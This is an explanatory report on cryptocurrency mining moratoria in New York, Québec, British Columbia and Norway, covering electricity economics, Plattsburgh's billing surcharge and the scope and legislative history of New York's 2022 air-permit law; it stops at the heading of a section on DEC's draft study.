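# Cryptocurrency mining moratoria in New York, Québec, Norway and other democracies

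## What is a mining moratorium, and what can a government withhold?

A cryptocurrency mining moratorium is a temporary halt on the approvals a new mine needs before it can start work, such as an environmental permit or an electricity connection. A mine is a warehouse or a yard of shipping containers full of specialised computers, which compete to add the next block of transactions to the ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin. The owner of the winning computer receives newly issued coins. The computers use a great deal of electricity. Since 2018, New York, Québec and British Columbia have each refused some kind of approval to new mines, and in November 2026 Norway's government announced that it would do the same. These governments did not raid sites or confiscate machines, and mines that already had power generally kept it.

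### How proof of work uses electricity

Bitcoin uses a computing contest called proof of work, rather than a bank, to decide which payments enter its ledger next. Each competing machine gathers pending transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a mathematical function whose output nobody can predict. If the output falls below a set target, the machine wins and its block joins the ledger. Otherwise it changes the number and tries again. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, for one machine or for the whole network. Bitcoin's software resets the target at regular intervals so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. If miners double the number of machines, the target becomes twice as hard to meet and the network still issues the same number of new coins.

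The winner's income consists of the new coins in the block (6.25 bitcoins in 2021, a figure that halves roughly every four years) and the fees that senders attach to their transactions. Gonzalez-Barahona (2021), in *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners*, starts from the assumption that miners as a group will not spend more than they expect to earn. That gives an upper limit on the electricity they can use in a year:

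$$E_{max} = \frac{(B \times M + F) \times P - A}{p}$$

Here B is the number of blocks in the year, M the new coins per block, F the year's fees in coins, P the price of a coin, A the yearly cost of machines and buildings, and p the price of a kilowatt-hour. The formula does not include the hash rate.

Gonzalez-Barahona's middle scenario, close to conditions in June 2021, has 52,560 blocks, fees of 100 bitcoins a day, a coin price of €30,000, equipment costs of €5 billion and electricity at €0.03 per kilowatt-hour. Miners then earn 365,000 bitcoins, worth €10.95 billion. After equipment costs, €5.95 billion remains for electricity, enough to buy about 198 billion kilowatt-hours. If the coin's price and spending on equipment both double, this limit doubles too, although the network handles no more payments. These figures are upper limits rather than measurements of actual use, and they assume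 that miners are rational and compete with one another. Gonzalez-Barahona offered the paper as a request for comments.

The number of transactions has little effect on the network's electricity use. In the example above, fees make up a tenth of miners' income. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) estimates that fees are 10 to 100 times smaller than the new-coin reward in many currencies. It concludes that a higher limit on transactions would add little to electricity use, and that fewer transactions or more efficient machines would save little. Fees could matter more in future, as the reward for each block keeps halving. For now, refusing a mine does not slow anybody's payments, and it lowers the network's ceiling on electricity use only to the extent that it pushes miners towards more expensive electricity.

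Lower electricity prices make mining more profitable, so miners look for cheap power. In *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia noted that many miners had tried to set up in Canadian provinces that run on hydroelectricity, partly because it is cheap and clean.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt measures how fast a site draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour is the amount it uses by drawing one megawatt for one hour. A 100-megawatt mine that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. The same multiplication would badly overstate consumption for a factory or a town, where demand rises and falls through the day, but mines run almost around the clock. The Greenidge plant in New York's Finger Lakes, a power station with a Bitcoin mine attached, is about this size. WXXI News' *Upstate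 NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (2026) gives the mine's capacity as 107 megawatts and counts more than 20,000 computers there.

The head of B.C. Hydro, British Columbia's provincial utility, estimated that all the mining companies asking for a connection would together use 16 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 1.5 million of its household customers. At that rate, a little under 11 megawatt-hours per household, a 100-megawatt mine running continuously would use about as much as 82,000 homes. The 21 projects that the province eventually stopped had asked for 1,403 megawatts, according to Electricity Forum's *BC Hydro suspends new crypto mining connections due to extreme electricity use*. The Government of British Columbia put their yearly demand at 11.7 million megawatt-hours, which is what they would use running at full power about 95% of the time.

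A government needs to know miners' demand in megawatts to judge whether the lines and power stations can cope on the coldest evening of winter, and their use in megawatt-hours to judge whether a province with a yearly surplus will still have one after they arrive.

### The permissions a new mine needs

In most places, a cryptocurrency mine needs planning consent from a local authority. In Norway, the municipality decides under the Planning and Building Act whether to allow a data centre, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*. In the United States, the equivalent power is zoning, which states delegate to their towns and counties. Councils there can often pause a whole class of building while they rewrite their rules, but this power depends on the state. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) finds 13 states with statutes that expressly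 provide for moratoria and two, Pennsylvania and Virginia, where local governments may not adopt them.

A mine that takes power from the public grid must also apply to the utility, which can stop the process at several points. In British Columbia, a large customer joins a queue and passes through three stages, each requiring a signed agreement. B.C. Hydro studies how the new load would affect its transmission system, then works out what equipment the connection needs, then builds the connection. In Québec, a mine of 50 kilowatts or more must first get authorisation from the provincial government under the conditions in Hydro-Québec's *Rate CB*. That threshold is a two-thousandth of the 100-megawatt example, so the rule covers very small operators. In Norway, a state directorate licenses power lines and similar infrastructure, and grid companies judge whether they have spare capacity.

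A mine can avoid much of this by sitting next to a power station and taking its electricity behind the meter, before it reaches the grid. The utility then has little to refuse. But if the station burns gas or another carbon-based fuel, its owner needs an air permit, and a large polluter in the United States must hold a Title V air permit and renew it periodically. In New York, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues these permits. In 2022 the state's legislature passed a statute, published in the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*, that barred DEC for two years from approving new permits for fossil-fuel plants that supplied proof-of-work mines behind the meter.

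Each of these refusals affects only the mines that need the approval being withheld. For example, a halt on air permits does not affect a mine that buys all its electricity from the grid, and a freeze on grid connections does not affect one that runs on its own gas turbines. In *A Pause on Proof-of-Work*, a white paper from Columbia University's climate law centre, Elkin concluded that New York's executive branch could, on its own authority, pause permits for mines joined to power plants, but would probably need new legislation to extend the pause to miners supplied entirely by the grid.

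The body that refuses a miner power is often not the one that made the decision. In December 2022 British Columbia's cabinet issued a direction to the province's energy regulator, the British Columbia Utilities Commission, which issued its order a week later. In January 2023 B.C. Hydro wrote to Conifex Timber, a forestry company that wanted to build two 150-megawatt sites, saying that both projects were out of the queue. Québec's government also acted through a regulator. In June 2018 it instructed the Régie de l'énergie, which approves Hydro-Québec's rates and conditions of service, to settle quickly the terms on which miners could buy power. *The blockchain industry in Québec* (2018), published by Hydro-Québec, describes the utility's response, a plan to reserve 500 megawatts for the industry. This was the origin of the dedicated block, a fixed quantity of power beyond which new miners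 could not get ordinary service.

### Moratorium, ban and the terms around them

A moratorium is meant to be temporary. The government usually promises to use the time for a study or new rules, and American courts look at whether it did. Bommarito advises local officials to set a fixed duration with an automatic expiry, and notes that courts most often uphold periods of six months to a year where state law sets no limit. New York's legislature allowed two years and ordered DEC to prepare a generic environmental impact statement, a study of the whole industry's effects. DEC published a draft only in 2025 (Arnold & Porter, *Cryptic No More*, 2025), after the moratorium had lapsed.

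A ban, unlike a moratorium, has no planned end. Politicians use the two words loosely. In June 2025 Norway's government said it wanted a "temporary ban" on new mining data centres, which would be a moratorium (Rasmussen, *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining*, 2025). A moratorium can also become a ban. British Columbia's halt was to last 18 months, but when it ran out in June 2024, the cabinet imposed another 18 months by regulation. That regulation, the Government of British Columbia's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024), has had no end date since it was amended in October 2025. A month later the province's legislators passed the *Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2025* (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2025), which lets the cabinet prohibit electricity service to miners "for a specified period or indefinitely".

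Grandfathering means letting existing sites, or applications already filed, continue under the old rules. A small difference in progress can decide whether an application qualifies. British Columbia exempted any high-voltage project whose owner had signed the agreement for the second study before 28 December 2022. Conifex's project at Mackenzie had reached the second study and stayed in the queue, while the company's two larger sites did not. By Electricity Forum's count, the halt exempted seven operating mines and six pending projects, 273 megawatts in all. Small mines were also exempt, because the rules for connections to the ordinary distribution network began at 2.5 or 5 megawatts, depending on the voltage.

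Utilities did not simply turn miners away because they have an obligation to serve, which is a duty to connect and supply customers who ask and who pay the set rate. B.C. Hydro must offer service at approved rates without "undue discrimination" between customers, so somebody with authority over it had to lift the duty before it could refuse them. The cabinet did this in the Government of British Columbia's *Direction to the British Columbia Utilities Commission Respecting Cryptocurrency Mining Projects* (2022), under the heading "Suspension of obligation to serve". Conifex took the province to court over the direction and lost, both at first instance and on appeal.

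Non-firm service is a milder measure. The customer gets a connection, but the contract lets the utility reduce the supply when demand peaks. Under Hydro-Québec's rate for miners, the company can call a limited number of curtailment periods, with advance notice, during which the mine must cut its use to an agreed level. This frees capacity for the few hours when the grid is short of it, but does little to reduce the mine's annual energy use, since the mine runs normally for the rest of the year.

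In 2021, provincial authorities in China ordered running mines to close, power companies cut off their electricity, and officials in some places seized machines. A moratorium such as New York's instead lets a running mine carry on until its owner asks for something new.

Norway's measures are the most recent. On 9 November 2026 the government announced a licensing scheme for data centres that will restrict cryptocurrency firms' access to land and electricity, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026). On the same day Statnett, the national grid operator, stopped reserving capacity for new data centres of any kind. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects that pause to last until at least August 2027, and writes in *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* that the scheme will admit no new mining sites and give existing ones no more grid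 capacity.

| Place | Date | What the authorities withheld | Stated length | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Québec | From June 2018 | Ordinary electricity service beyond a dedicated block | None | Mines of 50 kilowatts or more need the provincial government's authorisation |
| New York | November 2022 | Air permits for fossil-fuel plants that supply mines behind the meter | Two years | Lapsed in November 2024 |
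| British Columbia | December 2022 | New grid connections for mines above a minimum size | 18 months, then 18 more | A ban with no end date since October 2025 |
| Norway | Proposed June 2025, announced November 2026 | Licences for new mines; grid reservations for all new data centres | None for mines; until at least August 2027 for grid reservations | Grid pause in force, licensing scheme still to come |

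## What harm were the moratoria meant to prevent, and how large was it?

In March 2018 Plattsburgh, a city of about 20,000 people in far northern New York State, became the first in the United States to halt new commercial mines. Residents were angry about their electricity bills and also complained about noise and how few jobs the mines created. Elsewhere, opponents worried more about emissions. Of these harms, the effect on bills is the best measured.

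### Plattsburgh's quota of cheap power

Plattsburgh owns its electricity utility, the Municipal Lighting Department, which sells power at close to cost. Under a deal from the 1950s the city receives a fixed allotment of hydropower from a dam on the St. Lawrence River. VICE's *The City That Banned Bitcoin Mining* puts the allotment at 104 megawatts. Households normally paid about 4.5 cents a kilowatt-hour and industrial customers about 2 cents, when the national average was a little over 10. If the city needs more than its allotment, it has to buy the rest on the open market.

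By the winter of 2017 to 2018, Plattsburgh had two commercial mines running, which together used about a tenth of the city's electricity allotment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plattsburgh Puts Its Foot Down On Commercial Cryptomining Operations*, one drew 11 megawatts and the other 0.2. Coinmint, a company registered in Puerto Rico, owned the larger mine. Zafra, which looked after other people's machines for a fixed fee, owned the smaller one.

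The city could do little to turn miners away. State rules did not let the city's utility refuse a business, cap its consumption or raise the rate for a single customer. A miner needed only a building in an industrial zone, a building permit and enough capacity on the line. Colin Read, the mayor, told VICE that some newcomers wanted 20 or 30 megawatts each, and that without a halt miners could take 100 megawatts within two months.

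### How one customer's demand raised everybody's bill

The municipal utilities in New York that rely on cheap hydropower recover the cost of any extra power through a surcharge called the purchased power adjustment, which spreads that cost over every kilowatt-hour they sell, no matter who caused the need for it.

Suppose that in one winter hour the city needs 100 megawatts without its mines, hydropower costs $20 a megawatt-hour, and market power costs $200. (The prices are round numbers for illustration.) The city pays $2,000 for that hour. If an 11-megawatt mine raises demand to 111 megawatts, the city uses all 104 megawatts of its hydropower and buys the other 7 on the market. The total rises to $3,480, and the average cost of a megawatt-hour rises from $20 to about $31. The table shows who pays under this shared surcharge and under the rule that replaced it.

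| In one hour | No mine | Mine, shared surcharge | Mine, separate surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower used | 100 MWh | 104 MWh | 104 MWh |
| Market power bought | 0 | 7 MWh | 7 MWh |
| Total cost of power | $2,000 | $3,480 | $3,480 |
| Paid by the mine | – | $345 | $1,480 |
| Paid by everybody else | $2,000 | $3,135 | $2,000 |

With a shared surcharge, the mine adds $1,480 to the cost of power and pays $345 of it. Cold weather also raises costs. If a cold snap raises demand in the rest of the city to 110 megawatts, the average cost is already about $30 before any mine switches on, and the mine raises it to about $45.

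In January 2018 the two mines raised Plattsburgh's energy costs by more than $200,000, and the average household's total bill by more than 6%, according to the *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018) of the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. The Congressional Research Service put the increase at nearly $10 a month. The mayor said residents had come to him with bills $100 or $200 higher. Both accounts are probably right, because a home with electric heating used more power in the cold and also paid the surcharge on every unit. Its bill could rise by far more than the average, with mining causing only part of the increase. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise (2018) also listed the very cold December and January among the causes, but Read told Seven Days that bitter cold was not to blame for the overrun in February.

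Read also said that electricity bought on the market could cost 50 to 100 times as much as the city's own. Prices like that cannot have lasted long, because at $1 a kilowatt-hour, 50 times the industrial rate, $200,000 would buy 200 megawatt-hours, which Coinmint would have used in about 18 hours.

The surcharge raised factories' bills by the largest percentage because their normal rate was so low. One extra cent adds 22% to a 4.5-cent rate and 50% to a 2-cent rate. Mold-Rite Plastics, which employed nearly 500 people and drew 2.9 megawatts, told the council that its bill had gone up by $22,000. Its finance chief said after the hearing that further increases would force the company to consider layoffs.

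The potential harm was greater in smaller places. The municipal utilities gave the Commission estimates that a single 5-megawatt mine in the village of Akron would have raised the cost of power by about 54% and the average household's bill by about 30%. The New York Municipal Power Agency (2018), which buys power for 36 of these utilities, reported that a member whose demand had never exceeded 11 megawatts had received a request for another 5 megawatts.

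### The moratorium and what replaced it

On 15 March 2018 the council voted unanimously to halt new commercial mines for up to 18 months. Fortune (2018) reported that existing mines could keep running but not expand, and that violators faced fines of up to $1,000 a day. The council wanted time to write zoning, fire and electricity rules for a kind of business its codes were not written to cover.

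The billing problem had a faster remedy, a special rate that the municipal utilities had requested a month before. On the same day, the state's commissioners approved it in Albany, and it took effect on 23 March. The New York Municipal Power Agency's *Rider A* (2018) covers customers whose demand exceeds 300 kilowatts and who use more than 250 kilowatt-hours a year for each square foot of floor. Among the ordinary customers on members' systems, the heaviest user per square foot, a packaging company, used about 150. A customer above both thresholds pays a separate surcharge for the extra power bought on its account, as in the last column of the table. It must also deposit two months' estimated bills and pay in advance for any new equipment its connection needs. The utility refunds the equipment payment over ten years out of the customer's payments. The utilities asked for this security because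 miners had little invested in their buildings and could load their machines onto trucks and leave.

In October 2018 the council passed a local law that required a special permit for new or larger mines and set rules on fire safety, heat and nuisance. A few months later it voted five to one to lift the moratorium, which had lasted nearly a year. WAMC's *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium* reports that Patrick McFarlin, the councillor who proposed lifting it, called Rider A a "buttress" against rising rates. By then the price of Bitcoin had fallen a long way and Brienza expected no rush of new mines, so the new rules faced little demand at first. The City of Plattsburgh's *Local Law P-2 of 2026* (2026) proposes another moratorium, lasting 12 months and also covering AI data centres.

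### Did mining raise prices across upstate New York?

Most people in upstate New York have no hydropower quota and buy their electricity from large private utilities, which pass on a wholesale price. The grid operator calls on the cheapest power stations first, and the last station it needs sets the price for the area, adjusted for distance and congestion on the lines. A new mine makes the operator call on a more expensive station, which may raise bills for customers many miles away.

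In *When cryptomining comes to town*, the economists Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) tried to measure this effect by combining monthly records of electricity use in each town with wholesale prices from nearby generators. No public register of mines exists, so they searched local news and government documents and found evidence of mining in 15 communities in 12 upstate counties.

Comparing prices with consumption directly would mislead, since a cold month raises both. Benetton and colleagues needed something that changes miners' demand for electricity without changing what a household uses, and they chose the price of Bitcoin. When it rises, mining pays better and miners use more power. Economists call this an instrumental variable. The calculation has two steps:

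1. They estimated how the wholesale electricity price moves with the Bitcoin price. A 10% rise in Bitcoin went with a rise of about 1.4% in electricity.
2. They estimated how customers respond to that part of the change in electricity prices. For a 10% rise, households used about 0.7% less and small businesses about 1.8% less, so most of the increase ended up on their bills.

They then compared electricity prices at Bitcoin's average level in 2018, about $7,500, with a world in which it had stayed at its 2016 level of about $600. With their estimate for households, the ratio of the two wholesale prices is

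$$\left(\frac{7500}{600}\right)^{0.145} \approx 1.44$$

which means that mining made wholesale power about 44% more expensive. That works out at $88 a year for the average household and $168 for the average small business. Over the whole region it comes to $204 million for households and $92 million for small businesses. In an earlier version, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2022) had $189 million and $90 million.

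Benetton and colleagues estimate that local governments gained almost $40 million in tax revenue, about 14% of what customers lost. They compared towns in mining counties with other towns as the Bitcoin price changed, giving more weight to towns with similar climates and nearby power stations. They suggest that Bitcoin's rise from 2016 to 2018 could have brought mining towns about $70 more tax per resident. That figure looks too high because they scaled up the effect of a small price rise linearly, although their equation is in logarithms. The same coefficient gives about $16 when applied in logarithms, and their simpler before-and-after comparison gives about $30.

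The result for electricity bills depends almost entirely on the first step. Electricity and Bitcoin prices moved together closely, but attributing the whole movement to miners assumes that nothing else pushed electricity prices up while Bitcoin was booming. Bitcoin also peaked in the same cold winter that sent Plattsburgh over its quota. Benetton and colleagues control for temperature and for fixed differences between years, towns and utilities, and they get similar results using changes from one period to the next. Those checks would not fully remove the effect of a rise in the price of natural gas, which fuels many of the plants that set New York's electricity price.

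The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Benetton and colleagues note that their figure of just over $7 a month is close to the $10 reported in Plattsburgh. But the $10 comes from one exceptional month in a city where mines used a tenth of the power, while the $7 is an average across every month and every upstate household, including those in counties without a mine. Mining seems likely to have raised prices upstate, but it is much less certain that it raised them by this much.

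The study cannot show what a moratorium would save. Benetton and colleagues remark that business electricity use in Plattsburgh rose by almost 150% in January 2018, then went back to the pattern of a neighbouring town soon after the moratorium. But the moratorium left both existing mines running, so the new surcharge or the falling Bitcoin price better explains the drop.

The region does not lose all the money that customers overpay, because much of it goes to electricity companies. By the study's estimate, their revenue rose by up to $415 million and their profits by at least $62 million. In the economists' model, producers gain more than customers lose, so a ban could leave a community worse off overall. The economists suggest a windfall tax on electricity companies, higher prices for miners when other customers need power most, or quotas that change with demand. Two of the three acknowledge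 funding from Ripple, a company whose cryptocurrency does not use mining.

Where governments fix the price of electricity, shortages lead to rationing rather than higher prices. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 city areas in inland China that hosted mines with others, before and after mining took off in 2016. Investment in buildings and equipment fell by about 19% in the mining areas relative to the others, and wages fell by 10%. These are large effects for one industry, and since miners chose their locations, part of the gap may reflect other differences between the cities. Still, the results suggest that a town with cheap power can lose other employers when there isn't enough power for everyone.

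### Jobs, noise and emissions

The case against mining as a source of jobs is strong. New York's programme of cheap hydropower for new employers expects about 50 jobs per megawatt, and Mold-Rite had around 170. An employee at Coinmint's site told VICE that two or three people worked there full time, or less than one for every three megawatts. A company spokesman replied that it had paid "hundreds" of contractors, though most of their work would have ended once the mine was built.

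Miners had a better argument in Massena, two hours' drive away, where Coinmint planned to put a mine in a disused smelter and promised 150 jobs for 15 megawatts of power. That is ten jobs per megawatt, a fifth of the state's test, but the smelter employed no one. Officials there thought the mine was better than nothing, according to Planetizen's *Cryptocurrency Goes in Search of Cheap Power, Finds it in Small-Town America* (2018). In July 2018 the state approved special electricity rates for mining in Massena too.

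The tax revenue from mining depends on local arrangements. Plattsburgh's miners rented their buildings, so they added little to property values, and the city has no income tax. Elsewhere, governments often waive the taxes that miners would otherwise pay. A critic of the industry told The Daily Yonder (2022) that mining companies can get relief from corporate income tax and from sales tax on their electricity and building materials.

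Noise comes mainly from the fans that cool the machines. WAMC's *Plattsburgh Passes Cryptocurrency Regs, Maintains Moratorium* reported that a resident living near one mine told the council that the sound came right through the house and that people on the south side could not sleep. In April 2026 neighbours of a mine in North Tonawanda, near Buffalo, brought a class action over noise and vibration. Mondaq's *Data Centers In Court* lists it among a wave of similar suits, most of them at an early stage, so courts have made few findings on how bad the noise is.

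A mine's emissions depend on where its power comes from. The North Tonawanda mine sits beside a gas-fired power station whose owner, Digihost, told DEC it planned to emit 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is more than double the plant's total emissions over the seven years from 2016 to 2023, according to *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigns against such plants. A mine on hydropower emits almost nothing itself, but it can cause emissions elsewhere, since a city that has used up its hydropower buys from whatever station has power to sell.

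Defenders of mining say critics exaggerate the harm. Paradigm, an investment firm with money in cryptocurrency, objects in *Green Mining, Stable Grids* to press reports that blame mining, without giving data, for part of the rise in American emissions in 2025. It also objects, fairly, to comparisons based on electricity per transaction, since electricity use barely depends on the number of transactions.

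The industry's most useful reply is that a mine can switch off when power is scarce, which a plastics factory cannot easily do. Tom Pillsworth, Brienza's business partner, told VICE that miners would gladly pay for the city's extra power in very cold weather. Whether a mine switches off depends on what it is charged. In the worked example, a mine that cuts its demand from 11 megawatts to 4 saves the city $1,400 in that hour. The mine would keep all of that saving under Rider A. Under the shared surcharge it would keep only $265 and might well continue mining.

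## What did New York's 2022 law stop, and what did it leave running?

Plattsburgh's council halted new mines because of electricity bills, while New York's 2022 statewide law targeted greenhouse gases. The state law applied only to air permits for fossil-fuelled power plants that supplied a mine directly, so mines using grid power could open or expand as before.

### What each clause did

The law is bill A7389C, which became Chapter 628 of the Laws of 2022. It fills four pages in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021), and its restrictions take up about twenty lines.

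The first rule bars DEC from issuing a new permit to a generating plant that uses a carbon-based fuel and supplies behind-the-meter electricity, "in whole or in part", to a proof-of-work mine. Because of the words "in part", the rule covers a power station that sells nine-tenths of its output to the grid and keeps a tenth for its own machines. Read literally, "carbon-based" includes wood and landfill gas as well as coal and natural gas. The rule does not apply if a gas plant sells everything to the grid and a mine next door buys its power from the local utility, because the mine's electricity is not supplied behind the meter.

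Under the second rule, DEC may not renew a plant's air permit if the renewal would increase the electricity that the mine uses or allow it to increase, even if the owner has not asked for an increase. The act sets no baseline for measuring the increase. If a plant has been running well below its permitted emissions, its owner could add machines for years under the same permit, so even a renewal on identical terms could be read as allowing the mine to grow. The act leaves DEC to decide whether to block such a renewal.

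The law defines proof of work as any system in which competitors race to complete new blocks and the difficulty adjusts in a way that makes each of them use more energy. This includes Bitcoin but not currencies that use proof of stake, where people put up coins as a deposit instead of running a computing race. The definition sets no minimum size. It also leaves out every other kind of computing, so a gas plant built to power AI servers could still have applied for a permit.

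Under section 7, the act took effect when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 22 November 2022, and it applied only to applications filed after that date. Plural's *A 7389* (2021), a legislative tracking record, shows that the legislature sent her the bill that same day, 173 days after its final vote. Applications filed during that gap or earlier stayed under the old rules. The act also gave DEC no new power to revoke permits already in force.

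### Applying the act to four mines

| Mine | What the owner needs from DEC | Result under the act |
|---|---|---|
| A new gas-fired plant built to power a mine | A new air permit | Barred until 22 November 2024 |
| A new 100-megawatt mine on grid power | No air permit for its electricity supply | Unaffected |
| A gas plant with a mine, renewing its permit with no increase in mining | A renewed air permit | Not barred, but DEC may still refuse on other grounds |
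| The same plant, with a renewal filed before 22 November 2022 | A renewed air permit | Outside the act, even if the mine would grow |

The law's largest gap is that it does not cover mines that draw power from the grid. These may cause almost as much pollution as gas-fired mines, because a gas plant elsewhere on the grid often meets the extra demand. The law does not cover that plant either, because it already has its permit and does not supply the mine behind the meter.

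The third row also does not give the owner a right to a renewal. DEC could still refuse one under the Climate Act, the 2019 law that limits the state's emissions. It did so in June 2022, before the moratorium existed, when it denied the Greenidge plant's renewal because continued operation would be inconsistent with those limits, as City & State's *Finger Lakes cryptomining operation is inconsistent with climate law, state finds* (2022) reported.

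Greenidge is also the obvious example of the fourth row. It filed its renewal application before the act took effect, so the moratorium never applied to that application, and DEC approved it in 2025, according to Sierra Club's *DEC Approves Seneca Lake Bitcoin Mining Permit, Hochul's Environmental Backsliding Detailed* (2025). Yet *Environmental Hazard or Economic Boon?* (Mellins, 2022), a report for the news site New York Focus, described the bill as a halt on Greenidge's permits.

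The act does not regulate the purchase of power plants, although Anna Kelles, the Assembly member who wrote it, later described it to Pennsylvania legislators as a moratorium on buying retired fossil-fuel plants for mining (Kelles (2023)). Digihost took over a working gas-fired station in North Tonawanda, so it did not need to apply for a new one. The state approved the takeover before Hochul signed the act, according to Blockworks' *New York Hit With Lawsuit After Crypto Mining Facility Approval*. The station had previously sold the grid between 0.9% and 4% of what it could produce in a year. By Earthjustice's account, it switched to mining in early 2023, a few months into the moratorium, and began burning gas around the clock. In July 2024 North Tonawanda's city council passed its own two-year mining moratorium.

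The two gas-fired mines that worried campaigners most were both running during the moratorium. The act targeted plants that might have come after them.

### How the bill shrank

In the spring of 2021 New York Focus published an investigation of Greenidge, a mothballed coal plant on Seneca Lake that a Connecticut private equity firm had converted to gas and begun using to mine Bitcoin. *Dems in NYS Assembly allowed IBEW to veto cryptocurrency moratorium bill* (2021), on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that Earthjustice and the Sierra Club wrote to state officials in April to warn that as many as 30 old fossil-fuel plants could be converted in the same way. Kelles, then in her first term and representing Ithaca, took up the cause. She told Mantius (2021), in *Crypto mining moratorium bill targets big energy users*, that she supported cryptocurrency as long as it did not undermine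 the state's emissions targets.

Her first bill was much broader than the final one. It would have barred every mine in New York from operating, whatever its source of power, until the state finished an environmental study. That would have closed the hydropowered mines at Plattsburgh and Massena as well as Greenidge.

| Version | What it would halt | For how long | Deadline for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
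| Kelles's first bill, 6 May 2021 (New York State Assembly (2021)) | The operation of all mining centres | Three years | None, but no mine could run without it |
| Amended Senate bill, June 2021 (New York State Senate (2021)) | New air permits for carbon-fuelled plants that supply mines behind the meter, and renewals that increase mining | No end date | None |
| Final bill, 18 March 2022 | The same permits and renewals | Two years | One year |

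The first bill included a finding that a single cryptocurrency transaction uses as much energy as an American household does in a month. A month later, the Senate's bill made the same comparison for a whole block, which holds many transactions. That comparison is far too low for a block. Both bills also equated mining's global energy use with Sweden's, and Sweden uses roughly 130 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Spread over the year's 52,560 blocks, that is about 2.5 million kilowatt-hours each, well over 2,000 times a household's monthly use. The enacted findings give no figure for mining's energy use.

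The narrower bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 27 on 8 June 2021, two days before the session ended, but never reached a vote in the Assembly. Kelles blamed the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members had wired Greenidge's mining machines. The union's lawyer sent legislators a memo opposing the bill and told Kelles that 40 jobs were at stake. Assembly leaders then told her to resolve the union's objections before going further. She had also removed the bill's three-year limit after hearing that the Assembly would not pass the bill with one, and later concluded that an indefinite halt had put members off.

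The version that became law restored a time limit, now two years, and gave DEC a year to complete the study. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7389C* (2021) dates this version to 18 March 2022. The Assembly's Ways and Means Committee approved it by 20 votes to 15 on 25 April, and the full Assembly passed it by 91 to 56 the next day. The Senate passed it on 2 June by 35 to 28, three votes more than a majority of its 63 seats. These tallies are from LegiScan's *Votes*. Some press reports differ, including The Block's *What is next for New York’s crypto mining moratorium bill?* (2022), which has 95 to 52 for the Assembly.

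The industry lobbied hard in between. Mellins found that several firms had together spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the sponsors' press release, *Senator Parker and Assemblymember Kelles Push To Address Fossil Fuel Burning Power* (Parker, 2022), put the total in the millions. Industry lobbyists backed a rival bill from Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator James Sanders, which would have set up a 16-member task force to study cryptocurrency and report by December 2024, with no restrictions in the meantime. The Assembly passed that bill too, by 122 to 25.

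Vanel objected mainly to the delay, saying that a year or two in this industry was like ten years in others. He said the state did not make other industries stop while it studied them, and he thought it unfair to single out mining when data centres also used a lot of energy. Senator Jeremy Cooney of Rochester argued that cryptocurrency could help communities with little access to banks. Supporters of the moratorium replied that it did not affect anyone's ability to buy, hold or sell a coin. Kenny Burgos, an Assembly member from the Bronx who owned some cryptocurrency, remarked that most people of colour he knew had no plans to buy and run a power plant.

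Andrew Goodell, a Republican from Jamestown, made a better argument in the Assembly debate. A closed coal plant in his district, at Dunkirk, had never reopened on gas as planned, and he said western New York now drew power from a dirty coal plant in Pennsylvania. According to The Post-Journal's *Bitcoin Mining Pause Passes Assembly* (2022), he similarly expected miners to move elsewhere and use power that met lower standards than New York's. If he was right, the bill would reduce New York's emissions but might not reduce the world's. Eric Adams, the mayor of New York City, asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that the state would lose its competitive edge.

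Unlike the electricians, the health workers' union 1199 SEIU backed the bill, joining Earthjustice, the Sierra Club and other groups at an event for it in May 2022. Hochul waited until late November to sign it.

### A one-year study that outlasted the moratorium

The act told DEC, working with the Department of Public Service, to include every proof-of-work mine in the state in its generic environmental impact statement, even the grid-powered ones that the permit rules ignored. The study had to cover ten subjects:

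- how many mines there were, and where
- how much electricity each one used
- where that electricity came from, and from which fuels
- the greenhouse gases and other pollutants that resulted
- how far the industry was likely to grow
- the effect on the state's climate targets
- water use, water quality and the effects of cooling water
- health effects near the mines
- health effects across the state from greenhouse gases
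- social and economic costs and benefits

DEC had to post a draft on its website, take comments for 120 days and hold at least one public hearing in each of eight regions across the state. The final version was due by 22 November 2023, a year after the law was signed.

That schedule was very tight. To leave 120 days before the deadline, DEC had to publish the draft by 25 July 2023, about eight months after it started. Even then, it would have had no time to respond between the last comment and the final version. DEC also lacked much of the information it needed, because mines did not have to report their electricity demand to the state and the act did not change that.

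DEC and the Department of Public Service began work on the study in November 2022 (DeWitt 2022). DEC's first formal step, a draft scope listing what the study would cover, came on 10 January 2024, seven weeks after the finished study was due. DEC took comments on the draft until 9 February and announced the final scope on 10 April (New York State DEC 2024). A month before the moratorium ran out, Earthjustice and local campaigners called on Hochul to comply with the law and publish the study.

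The moratorium lapsed on 22 November 2024, before DEC had completed the study. The act did not tie the end of the pause to the end of the study, so DEC's delay used up the time the legislature had allowed. A later bill, summarised by BillTrack50, would have continued the pause until a year after the study was complete and barred new mines from the grid where a connection threatened reliability or affordable rates. When Hochul paused DEC permits for large data centres in July 2026, she tied that pause to the completion of a study instead of a date, according to The National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026).

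### What the draft found

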